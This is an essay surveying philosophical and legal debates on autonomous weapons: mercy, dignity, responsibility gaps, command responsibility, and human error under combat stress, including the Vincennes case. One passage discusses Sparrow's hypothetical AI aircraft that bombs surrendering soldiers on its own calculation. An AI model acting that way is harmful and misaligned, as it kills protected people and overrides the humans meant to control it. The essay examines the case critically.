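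Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, saw a German soldier bathing behind enemy lines. The man was a lawful target, because a soldier who is off his guard has not surrendered. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the same war, had a clear shot at an Austrian officer lighting a cigarette. Lussu could not bring himself to fire and offered the rifle to his corporal, who also refused.

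In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) bases an argument on people's ability to refuse an order to kill, as soldiers often have. An autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected a target, so removing people from the point where the weapon delivers its force makes it impossible for them to revise the decision to kill. He counts that as a loss because killing is rarely desirable, even when it is permissible.

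He does not say that the man in the bath has a right to live. On the usual view, enemy soldiers have no claim on each other not to be killed. But pity and mercy can be good reasons to spare someone who has no right to be spared.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* argues that the choice itself has value, whatever the soldier's reasons for making it. As long as someone can decline to use lawful force, it argues, war does not become "a fully scripted process of organized violence". This seems too generous, because it also finds value in the choice of an operator who spares only people who look like the operator's own family.

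MacIntosh, a philosopher who defends fire-and-forget autonomous weapons, distrusts human discretion for this kind of reason. He writes that people who enforce the law are partial, weak-willed and easily exhausted, whereas robots could be "unbiased engines of legal purpose". Graves's German died because the next man to hold the rifle felt differently, and that is an unfair way to decide who lives. But the law permits soldiers to spare a lawful target without requiring it, so a machine that enforced the law perfectly could kill every one of these men. It may be better to spare some of them unfairly than to spare none.

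Mercy can also endanger others, because the man in the bath may later kill one of Graves's men. Leveringhaus concedes that a large enough fall in casualties could justify losing the chance of mercy, since sparing the man is not a duty owed to him. He thinks that those who want autonomous weapons must prove that the weapons would save that many lives.

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) instead places the burden of proof on those who ask governments to give up a potentially transformative technology. Neither side can settle the matter with Walzer's five anecdotes, which show that soldiers sometimes hold their fire but not how often. It is therefore hard to know how many lives this ability to refrain saves.

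A programmer could perhaps set the weapon not to attack people who are bathing, and some bathers would live because of it. But Lussu changed his mind because of what he saw, not because he had a policy about cigarettes. A programmer would have to guess beforehand which sights ought to change someone's mind.

Another objection is that existing weapons have already removed much of the mercy from killing, so it may be too late to worry about losing it. Bomber pilots at high altitude, for example, seldom see anyone they might pity. Leveringhaus replies that these pilots still have to decide whether to press the button. He accepts that an operator supervising a fast automatic weapon may have almost no chance to override it, and that his argument therefore makes many established weapons look worse than people usually assume.

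Of the arguments here, this one most directly supports requiring an operator for every attack. It also supports more human control than the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires. The operator of a fire-and-forget missile selects the target but may be unable to call the missile off when the target turns out to be a man with his trousers down. An operator who selects ten tanks at once has one opportunity for mercy instead of ten. If the power to refrain matters, the operator should keep watching and be able to abort for as long as the weapon's speed allows.

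### Does the victim deserve a human decision?

Many opponents of autonomous weapons say the weapons violate human dignity. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and should not hold the power of life and death over people. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026), published on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, makes a humanitarian case for the same limit.

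*Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* distinguishes a formal sense of dignity, in which everyone has it, from a material sense, which specifies what it consists of. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts the formal claim, but they disagree about whether dignity includes having a human consider your case before killing you.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that a decision to kill needs a human moral agent, and he compares it to a court's decision. A defendant is entitled to have people hear the evidence, ask whether the rule fits the case, and allow an appeal. Software that convicted fewer innocent people would still deny the defendant this. Asaro thinks killing in war is arbitrary unless a person with enough information and time has considered whether to take the lives at stake. A commander can delegate that task to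 another responsible person but not to a machine.

If software becomes better than soldiers at recognising civilians, Asaro would use it to advise the soldiers. The ICRC's *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025) similarly argues that military AI should only support human decisions. Heyns also considered the person under attack, who can at least hope that a human enemy will see a fellow human being, but has nobody to appeal to when the attacker is a machine.

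The comparison is flawed because soldiers do not get a hearing. In Leveringhaus's example, an artillery operator fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. The shell may kill several soldiers or none, and nobody has considered the lives of those who die. They are killed because they were combatants and were where the shell landed. Leveringhaus distinguishes a person's decision to send a weapon against enemy combatants from the weapon's "micro-choice" of one combatant over another. If the mortar does not violate anyone's dignity, he sees no reason why the micro-choice should. Mines are a stronger example, since the person who lays one may be asleep or dead when it goes off.

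Someone defending the dignity argument could answer that the artillery operator at least knows what it is to die, and runs some risk of it. Leveringhaus points to NATO's air campaign in Kosovo, in which pilots received coordinates, released their bombs from 15,000 feet and went home. He doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. A Reaper crew runs no risk, so a requirement of shared danger would rule out the Reaper as well as the autonomous weapon.

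He concludes that either all of these ways of killing threaten dignity or none does. Asaro could reply that all of them do, and that people have become too comfortable with artillery. That would be consistent, but his argument would then count against much of modern war, not just autonomous weapons.

The people at risk may well also prefer a lower chance of dying, even if it means that no human thinks about the decision to kill them. The historian Brian Williams has argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's ground operations, which were far more destructive. Those drones had human crews, so the example shows a preference for less destruction, not for machines.

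Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, objects that such a preference is nearly coerced. The villagers are choosing between two ways for other people to endanger them, and they probably did nothing to cause the war. He is right that their preference does not make the attacks just. But opponents of autonomous weapons invoke dignity on behalf of the people who might be killed, so it would be odd to ignore which risk those people prefer.

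If Asaro is right, every use of force needs a person who has properly considered it. He says that an untrained operator who must hurry through a list of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton. That standard would also rule out an artillery crew that receives only coordinates, unless someone else had considered the people being targeted. If the artillery reply succeeds, dignity requires only a responsible decision to launch the attack.

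### What soldiers owe their enemies

Sparrow bases his own argument on respect. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 claim that whatever we do to people intentionally, we must do to them as persons, even when we are trying to kill them. Soldiers show this respect by asking whether someone is a combatant before they shoot. According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow argues that when a machine selects the target, nobody has really decided that this person should be killed.

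Sparrow recognises the objection that the machine may simply be a tool. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who it will kill, yet most people accept cruise missiles. If that officer can respect the people at the coordinates, perhaps an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can also respect the people it kills.

So Sparrow appeals to convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Shared attitudes partly determine what counts as contempt. Sparrow cites survey evidence that people strongly dislike the idea of robots licensed to kill, and concludes that sending one treats the enemy with contempt. He would class autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves.

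Sparrow's *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016) admits that this category is hard to defend on the usual grounds, which are that a weapon cannot spare civilians or that it causes terrible suffering. Even anti-personnel mines can be laid behind marked fences where no civilian will go, and permitted weapons also cause terrible suffering.

Jenkins and Purves were not persuaded. With Skerker, they point out that poison gas and napalm are cruel to the people they hit, but autonomous weapons need not be. They also think that a machine that reliably spared civilians could show more respect, by Nagel's own standard, than a soldier who did not. Another weakness of Sparrow's survey evidence is that attitudes change. If people came to regard autonomous weapons as ordinary, his argument would lose much of its force, even though nothing would have changed for the victims.

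Skerker and colleagues therefore look for a firmer basis, which they find in an unwritten contract between soldiers. It explains why enemy soldiers can kill each other without wronging each other:

1. A person normally has a right not to be killed.
2. By taking on a soldier's role, people give up that right to enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and the enemy gives up the same right in return.
3. One can give up a right in this way only to someone who can bear duties, which includes understanding the value of a life and knowing when to hold back.
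4. A machine cannot bear duties, so no soldier has given a machine permission to attack.
5. An officer cannot pass on a permission to something that is incapable of holding it.

They compare the officer to a business executive who cannot hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Rifles and long-range missiles are acceptable on this account because the soldier, not the weapon, does the targeting. The moral boundary in the contract is roughly the same as the technical boundary in the Pentagon's definitions.

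No soldier has signed this contract. Because the arrangement benefits both sides, Skerker and colleagues treat soldiers as if they had agreed to it. If autonomous weapons reduced suffering on both sides, soldiers would seem to have the same reason to agree to those. Skerker and colleagues could reply that a machine cannot hold a permission, whatever the benefits. But perhaps the machine doesn't need one if the officer holds the permission and uses the machine to act on it. One of their own comparisons is an accountant who may not send a client's papers to another firm. That accountant can still run the figures through tax software without betraying the client.

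They offer the contract to explain why killing by robot strikes many people as grotesque, not to convert philosophers who deny that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill. One of the three admits to not sharing the feeling that death by robot is worse than death by terrorist.

If the contract argument is sound, a person must select whoever the weapon attacks. This supports having an operator for every attack, or at least for every group of targets, but the argument does not require the operator to think for long. Sparrow's argument requires as much human involvement as people regard as respectful, which is presumably more than a commander's order to search an area and kill what is there.

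### Do soldiers lose the ability to judge?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor is more concerned with how automation affects the soldiers who use it. She follows Aristotle in thinking that people learn to judge well by practice, much as they learn a craft. Soldiers acquire moral skill by facing real choices and living with the results. If machines make those choices, soldiers get less practice and their skill decays, as craft skills did when factories automated the work. Vallor calls this *moral deskilling*. It may leave an army with nobody competent to step in when a machine cannot handle a situation.

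In *Crimes of dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons weaken the moral agency of everyone involved in an attack, from commander to operator, and encourage them to devalue the people they target. They compare these weapons with historical episodes of systematic killing, in which people sorted their victims into categories and applied violence through procedures that spread responsibility across many people.

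Practice does not always make people better, though. Aristotle noted that people become bad musicians, as well as good ones, by playing. An operator who has approved two hundred strikes may have learned to check each one carefully or to approve them without checking. Armies could also maintain soldiers' moral skills through exercises, as airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, but nobody dies in an exercise, and soldiers may need to learn partly from real deaths.

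Practice in making moral decisions can also harm the soldiers who get it. Erich Riesen's *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) defends these weapons partly because they could spare soldiers the psychological and moral harm of killing. If that harm is serious enough, keeping soldiers practised in moral judgment seems a poor reason to make them decide whether to kill.

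Strawser, writing with Mike Robillard, agrees that societies exploit soldiers when they impose terrible choices on people unequipped to make them. But he and his co-authors on the 2015 paper conclude instead that a society should choose soldiers who are reasonably capable of making such decisions. This is more convincing as an account of what a society owes its soldiers than as a reply to Riesen, since capable people can suffer from their decisions too.

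Vallor's worry is a reason to keep enough people in practice at difficult decisions, such as whether to strike a house with a family inside, but not to require an operator for every attack. A navy could leave incoming missiles to an automatic gun and lose little, because shooting down a missile involves hardly any moral choice. For the difficult decisions, operators have to make these decisions themselves, because an operator who spends a year confirming targets that software has picked may get no more practice than one whom the army took out of the loop altogether.

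## Who is responsible when no person chose the target?

An army that takes the operator out of the loop loses the person it would normally question after a bad strike. If nobody else can fairly be held responsible for the harm, philosophers call the result a *responsibility gap*. A gap can exist even when investigators know exactly what happened and who took part, because perhaps none of those people deserves the blame.

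### Machines that learn

Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article mostly about civilian machines. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. This works well for ordinary machines, because operators can learn from the manual what to expect and so accept responsibility when they switch the machine on. The owner of a candle is responsible if it burns a house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

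Machines that learn while they work don't fit the usual ways of assigning responsibility. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss a meeting that was expensive to miss. Nobody instructed the lift to do that, and its maker could not have predicted it because the lift had been changing its own settings. A machine that learns by trial and error must also make some errors. Matthias thinks a good average record does not solve the problem, because it doesn't guarantee what the machine will do in a particular case.

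### Sparrow's three suspects

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

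The programmers are to blame only if they were careless. They may have warned the army about the machine's limits, and a machine that learns will make choices they could not predict or control. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. Whoever orders the barrage accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this is fair for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But the more a machine really chooses its own targets, the less the commander's orders determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commander for the machine's choices.

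The remaining candidate is the machine, but holding it responsible would require some way to punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. The army could scrap the aircraft, but that would hardly satisfy the dead soldiers' families. If a machine could suffer as a person does, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

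Sparrow compares weapons that choose their own targets to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to be blamed. He concludes that using these weapons is unjust either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow gives two reasons why someone must be responsible. First, killing people without anyone answering for it disrespects them by treating them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Second, war crimes trials could not work without defendants. The second reason alone would not rule out punishing the commander, because commanders who expected punishment for whatever the machine did would probably be more careful. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that it is wrong to punish people for what they could not control.

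The argument also depends on machines much more independent than most existing weapons. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that the autonomous weapons of the time were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. The Harpy, which attacks radars by crashing into them, is one of these autonomous weapons.

### What the operator adds

Having an operator select the target seems to close the responsibility gap. The operator can see the target, knows what the missile will do and can decline to fire, which satisfies Matthias's conditions. If the operator fires at surrendering soldiers, the operator is the obvious person to prosecute.

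Sparrow agrees that requiring human approval avoids his dilemma in the short to medium term. He doubts that armies will keep the requirement, because an enemy can jam the link to the operator and combat may become too fast for people.

He also thinks the problem can arise even with an operator present. He describes a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot shoots down an ally, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. Matthias similarly says that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. An operator therefore closes the gap only when they know enough to disagree with the software.

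### Is blame the right thing to worry about?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the people those children killed. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to a person or machine that is not competent to do it.

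They accept a different responsibility gap. Suppose engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard, and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it and kills people. Nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge stronger could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, an autonomous weapon might meet a proper standard of reliability and still occasionally kill a civilian. Those who deployed it may owe compensation without deserving blame.

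Simpson and Müller judge the weapon by whether it shares out risk fairly. Their example is a population of 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them will probably die.

- One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths.
- Another reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Only 11 deaths are expected, but a minority is in more danger for everyone else's benefit.
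- A further policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. It leaves 10 expected deaths and makes nobody worse off.

They object to the second policy but not to the last, which they think autonomous weapons could resemble. The army's own soldiers would no longer be in danger, and enemy civilians would be somewhat safer than before. They would regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them, provided that the weapons endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and as little as the technology allows.

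The calculation assumes that the war will happen anyway. Simpson and Müller concede that governments may go to war more readily when their own soldiers are safe. Civilians who would otherwise have lived in peace would then be in the position of the unlucky million. If risk is all that matters, having an operator is worthwhile only if it makes civilians safer.

### The commander's share

Sparrow's challenge is that someone must answer for the part of the killing that a soldier would normally do, apart from any responsibility held by the politicians who start wars or the companies that sell weapons. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, says this responsibility falls on operators and, above all, on commanders, who already share it when their soldiers are human.

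Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who raped a 14-year-old Iraqi girl with others from his platoon, then murdered her and her family. Before the crime, Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green was guilty, but his superiors were also to blame for leaving him armed and on duty. Schieman thinks a commander who deploys a capable but morally blind machine is in a similar position.

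Commanders can meet this duty by limiting where and when they use the machine. The US Navy's Captor, a mine from the 1970s, released a torpedo when it detected what sounded like a Soviet submarine. It could not account for politics or civilian shipping, so commanders had to place it where a mistake was unlikely.

But Green's superiors had plenty of warning. The difficult case for Schieman is a weapon that passes every test and then does something nobody foresaw. He says if holding the commander responsible seems unfair, "so much the worse for fairness", since command has always been a heavy burden. That may be the right attitude for an officer, but Schieman is accepting the injustice Sparrow complained of rather than showing that there is none.

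In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a sufficiently senior person could volunteer to sign what they call a blank check, accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. The victims' relatives would then have someone to hold to account, and the volunteer could hardly complain of unfairness. But the volunteer can agree to take the blame for what the machine does without being at fault for it.

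### Can a group be responsible?

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) denies that there is a gap in moral responsibility. He argues that if leaders use a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable, they are responsible when it kills the wrong people. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the danger share that responsibility.

Miller uses an ordinary drone strike to explain how responsibility is shared. A soldier reports a man digging in the distance. A drone crew studies close-up video and correctly concludes that he is burying a bomb. The commander gives the order and the operator fires. Each person is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death, because they were all working towards the same end. An army's rules may still make the commander alone formally accountable. Miller thinks armies can close gaps in formal accountability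 by redesigning these roles so that each important check is somebody's job.

When many people share responsibility, each person's share can become very small. Miller would let punishment vary with each person's contribution, with commanders usually punished more than their subordinates, and would consider making a whole unit criminally liable.

He would ban weapons with a human out of the loop, and he prefers a human in the loop wherever that works militarily. But he thinks a human on the loop may be acceptable in three situations:

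1. The operator has enough time and information to judge each target and override the machine.
2. So many attackers arrive at once that nobody could judge them individually, but the operator can stop the whole defence.
3. A single attacker threatens a massacre and there are civilians nearby. The operator could press the override but has no time to make an informed decision.

Miller describes the last two as moral dilemmas and says the right answer may vary with the circumstances. The third is hard to reconcile with his ban. An operator who cannot make an informed decision adds little, so responsibility rests almost entirely with the commanders who chose to deploy the weapon. If that is enough for this weapon, it is unclear why it would not be enough for one with no override.

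### What the law covers

A commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits murder, and existing law can deal with that. Prosecutors would have more trouble with a commander who knew the weapon might hit civilians and took the risk. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court has interpreted this as excluding people who foresee that harm might result and accept the risk.

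*Command responsibility* has a lower threshold. It makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Schieman says the precedent covers both what a commander knew and what the commander should have known. Additional Protocol I also covers superiors who had information that should have alerted them and did not take all feasible measures within their power.

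But a weapon is not a subordinate in the legal sense. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* points out that the doctrine requires a relationship between people, and a subordinate whom a court could punish for the underlying crime. When Sparrow's aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers, it commits no crime in law, so the commander has not failed to prevent a subordinate's crime.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the doctrine of command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Developers and procurement officers could then count as commanders too. This would cover more of the people who shape an attack, but it stretches the idea of command a long way, since a developer cannot order a battalion to stop using the software. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy,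 which may make them cautious.

Adding an operator does not close the responsibility gap in criminal law, because an operator who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter has no criminal intent either. People chose the target of the mistaken Kabul strike in 2021, and the Pentagon disciplined none of them. Criminal law often leaves human mistakes in war unpunished, so this part of the gap also exists for weapons that are not autonomous.

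*State responsibility* covers some of what remains. A state is answerable for its armed forces' violations of the law of war and may have to pay compensation, and nobody has to prove which soldier was at fault, so it matters little whether a person or a machine picked the target. But a reasonable mistake may not count as a violation, and payment can take decades. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of Congo $325 million over the conduct of Ugandan forces, which had left in 2003. An award between governments also does little for Sparrow's relatives, who want to know who made the decision and why.

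### An operator to take the blame

Some critics worry that having an operator makes it too easy to find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 1979 operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of its core melted. Newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, and the readings the operators did have suggested there was too much. Managers had also put off dealing with a filter that kept clogging.

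In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking down before the crash and deserved some of the blame, but the people who had turned off the automatic braking received much less of it.

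This does not always happen. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame when an accident immediately attracts publicity and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. An operator who approved a strike on a wedding would be in that position.

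Her cases are civilian and concern public perceptions more than legal liability. They do not show that any army keeps operators in order to blame them. But commanders and manufacturers would both benefit if operators took the blame, so this arrangement could arise without anyone planning it. Porter, Ryan and Habli make the same criticism of putting a human in the loop to close responsibility gaps. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) also warns against placing responsibility on the wrong people, and notes that many states are teaming people with military AI rather than replacing them.

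The danger grows if operators often approve targets without checking them. Removing the operator would end this unfairness but bring back Sparrow's problem. It is better to give operators enough control to deserve the responsibility.

### One truck on a valley road

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a valley road for rocket launchers. In trials, it mistook a civilian vehicle for a launcher in 1% of attacks, compared with 3% for human crews. No better version exists. The commander knows these figures and has checked that the road has been empty for a week. The munition finds a truck carrying irrigation pipes and destroys it, killing a farmer and his daughter.

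In a second version, the munition first sends a blurred picture to an operator, who has ten seconds to approve or reject the target, and she approves it.

| Account | The munition chooses alone | The operator approves a blurred picture |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, if its learning made the error unpredictable | The operator, but only if she had real control |
| Sparrow | The commander, if this is like a stray shell; nobody, if the machine really chose | The operator, unless relying on the software excuses her |
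| Simpson and Müller | Nobody is to blame, though the family may be due compensation | The same, unless she broke the rules for its use |
| Schieman | Above all the commander | The commander and the operator |
| Miller | The commander and any designers or makers who knew the risk, jointly | The same people and the operator, jointly |
| Criminal law | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| State responsibility | The state, if the attack broke the law | The same |
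| Elish (who gets the blame, not who deserves it) | No operator is there to take it | Probably the operator |

Miller would also object to using the first munition at all if nobody could override it. The operator's ten seconds to override it formally meet that demand and give the newspapers someone to blame, but they hardly make the farmer and his daughter any safer.

Now suppose the operator has two minutes and a picture clear enough to show the pipes and the girl in the passenger seat. If she still approves the strike, she is responsible on all of the philosophers' accounts, and a prosecutor may have a case against her.

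## How well do people judge under combat conditions?

An operator with two minutes to decide and a clear picture of a possible target may still choose wrongly if she has been awake since yesterday or lost a friend that morning. People in combat can misperceive what is in front of them, or see it correctly and reason badly about it. They may also know what they ought to do and fail to do it out of anger, fear or loyalty.

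Abuse and mistaken identification need different remedies, because a better display won't stop a soldier from kicking a prisoner, and an ethics class would not have helped the crew of the USS Vincennes recognize that the plane they shot down was an airliner.

### The airliner that seemed to dive

The Vincennes was an American cruiser with Aegis, a combat system that tracks many ships and aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. On 3 July 1988 it was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran also used that airfield for warplanes and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. About seven minutes after detecting the airliner, the crew fired two missiles at it and killed 290 people.

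Most accounts of mistakes in war depend on memory, but the USS Vincennes had recorded its own data. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared those recordings with the crew's testimony. It found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked properly and that the crew had misreported what it showed.

The crew's first error was misidentifying the plane. Aircraft answer electronic queries with codes, some of which are typical of military aircraft. A sailor selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds he left the console's receiver set to pick up codes from the area around the airport. It picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight,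 but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification.

The second error concerned the airliner's altitude. The plane climbed throughout its flight, and the reports the captain received were correct until it was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began to report that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. He was afraid the others had forgotten it, so he broke in on the command circuit whenever he could, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's air defence adviser passed the reports on without checking them against his own screen. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said later. An inexperienced officer held the post that would normally have provided a second check.

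Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at high speed to keep the other pointed at the boats. Equipment was falling in the control room and the lights on the displays were flickering. The airliner had not answered repeated warnings, perhaps because its pilots were busy talking to air traffic control. Rogers had considered firing when it was 20 miles away but waited until it was about ten miles away, when it was above 12,000 feet and still climbing.

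Fogarty brought in a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how the petty officer could have reported the opposite of what his screen showed. They suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the petty officer called out the plane's distance, which was falling, and others took it for the altitude. Either way, this was a failure of perception, because shooting the plane down would have been ordinary self-defence if it had been an attacking F-14.

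Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an attacker could still have struck from 13,000 feet. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crist seems more likely to be right. Rogers had been holding fire because he lacked confirmation, and the reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

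That is some support for trusting the machine, but Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and its designers had never said it could. People had to infer the type of plane from its altitude, its codes and the lack of any reply. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of the Sides, another American warship that was outside the gunfight, correctly judged the same plane non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

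Altitude appeared on the individual consoles but not on the large screens that the captain watched, so Crowe wanted those screens to show whether a plane was climbing or descending. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any important report that arrived just before the captain fired. Fogarty asked for research on stress, including whether the navy could develop a psychological profile for people in these jobs.

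Without the ship's recordings, the crew's mistake might well have become the official history. Crowe at first told the public the plane had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### When every report agrees

Infantry rarely have recordings of that kind. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, had taken casualties, and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Smoke from burning ammunition was drifting up the ridge. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-powered scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed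 it.

Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A panicked call came over the radio. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He still argues that a person should make such decisions, though he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped.

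The platoon leader's reasoning is hard to fault, and he describes no anger or recklessness. Given what his men told him, firing was the sensible decision, and a more virtuous leader would probably have fired too.

The agreement between his sources may have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are likely to assume that movement on a ridge is the enemy. If the snipers and the machine-gunners had both heard about the radio messages, their reports were not fully independent. Ramos does not say whether they had, and he is remembering events from 17 years earlier. Similarly, three other people on the Vincennes supported the claim that the plane was descending, but Crowe was not sure that they had reached that conclusion independently. A commander in this position needs a report from someone who hasn't been told what the others expect to see.

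Fear seems to make people rely more on their expectations. In a 2012 experiment, Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues showed 36 police officers videos of suspects who either drew a gun and fired or surrendered. In some rounds, a device shot small plastic bullets back at the officers. With the device on, officers more often shot suspects who were surrendering, although their eye movements had hardly changed. The researchers concluded that anxious officers acted more on what they expected and less on what they saw.

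A plastic bullet is a weak substitute for a real one, and the officers knew that nobody on the screen could die. The experiment can show the direction of the effect but not how often soldiers make the same mistake. People probably also differ a good deal in how they decide under stress. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* (2023) links soldiers' decisions under stress to their personality, resilience and aerobic fitness, which gives some support to Fogarty's idea of choosing crews partly by temperament.

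### Five days without sleep

In a more realistic experiment, published in 2001, the Norwegian researcher Larsen studied 44 military cadets on a week-long combat course. After five days without sleep, the cadets received orders to attack a small camp with live ammunition. They expected to find lifelike dummies there, but the figures were living people, and instructors had secretly disabled the rifles. The people kept still while the team leaders scouted the camp, then began to move visibly once the teams were in position, before the order to fire.

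Twenty-six cadets pulled the trigger, and 15 of them said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. The other 11 had noticed something, such as people moving, but tried to shoot anyway. Of the 18 cadets who held their fire, 16 had realised that the figures were alive, but only one of them tried to warn the rest.

The 15 cadets who noticed nothing made an error of perception. The error of the 11 is harder to identify. They may have been too tired to work out what the movement meant, or they may have understood and obeyed the order anyway, and talking to them afterwards can't easily establish which. The most worrying group is probably the 15 who saw the people and rightly held their fire, but said nothing while their teammates tried to shoot. The acting sergeant, by contrast, spoke up and insisted that the parcel on the motorbike was a child.

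Stress may affect speech in particular. Among police officers in a simulated emergency, those with a larger rise in one blood marker of stress performed better overall, but their spoken communication was worse than their tactics. Crews can partly compensate if the commander asks each member about any doubts before a strike, so that nobody has to interrupt.

Larsen's experiment does not show how much of this was due to lack of sleep, since it seems to have had no rested cadets for comparison. The cadets could also reasonably assume that their instructors would not put people in front of live rifles, which gave them a good reason to fire that soldiers in a real village would not have.

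In a study published in 2010, Olsen and colleagues tested 92 cadets from Norway's army and naval academies twice, first when rested and then near the end of an exercise in which the cadets slept about two and a half hours a night for five days. Each time, the cadets read five moral dilemmas and chose the four most important of 12 arguments about them. Their score was roughly the percentage of their choices that appealed to moral principles rather than to rules or self-interest.

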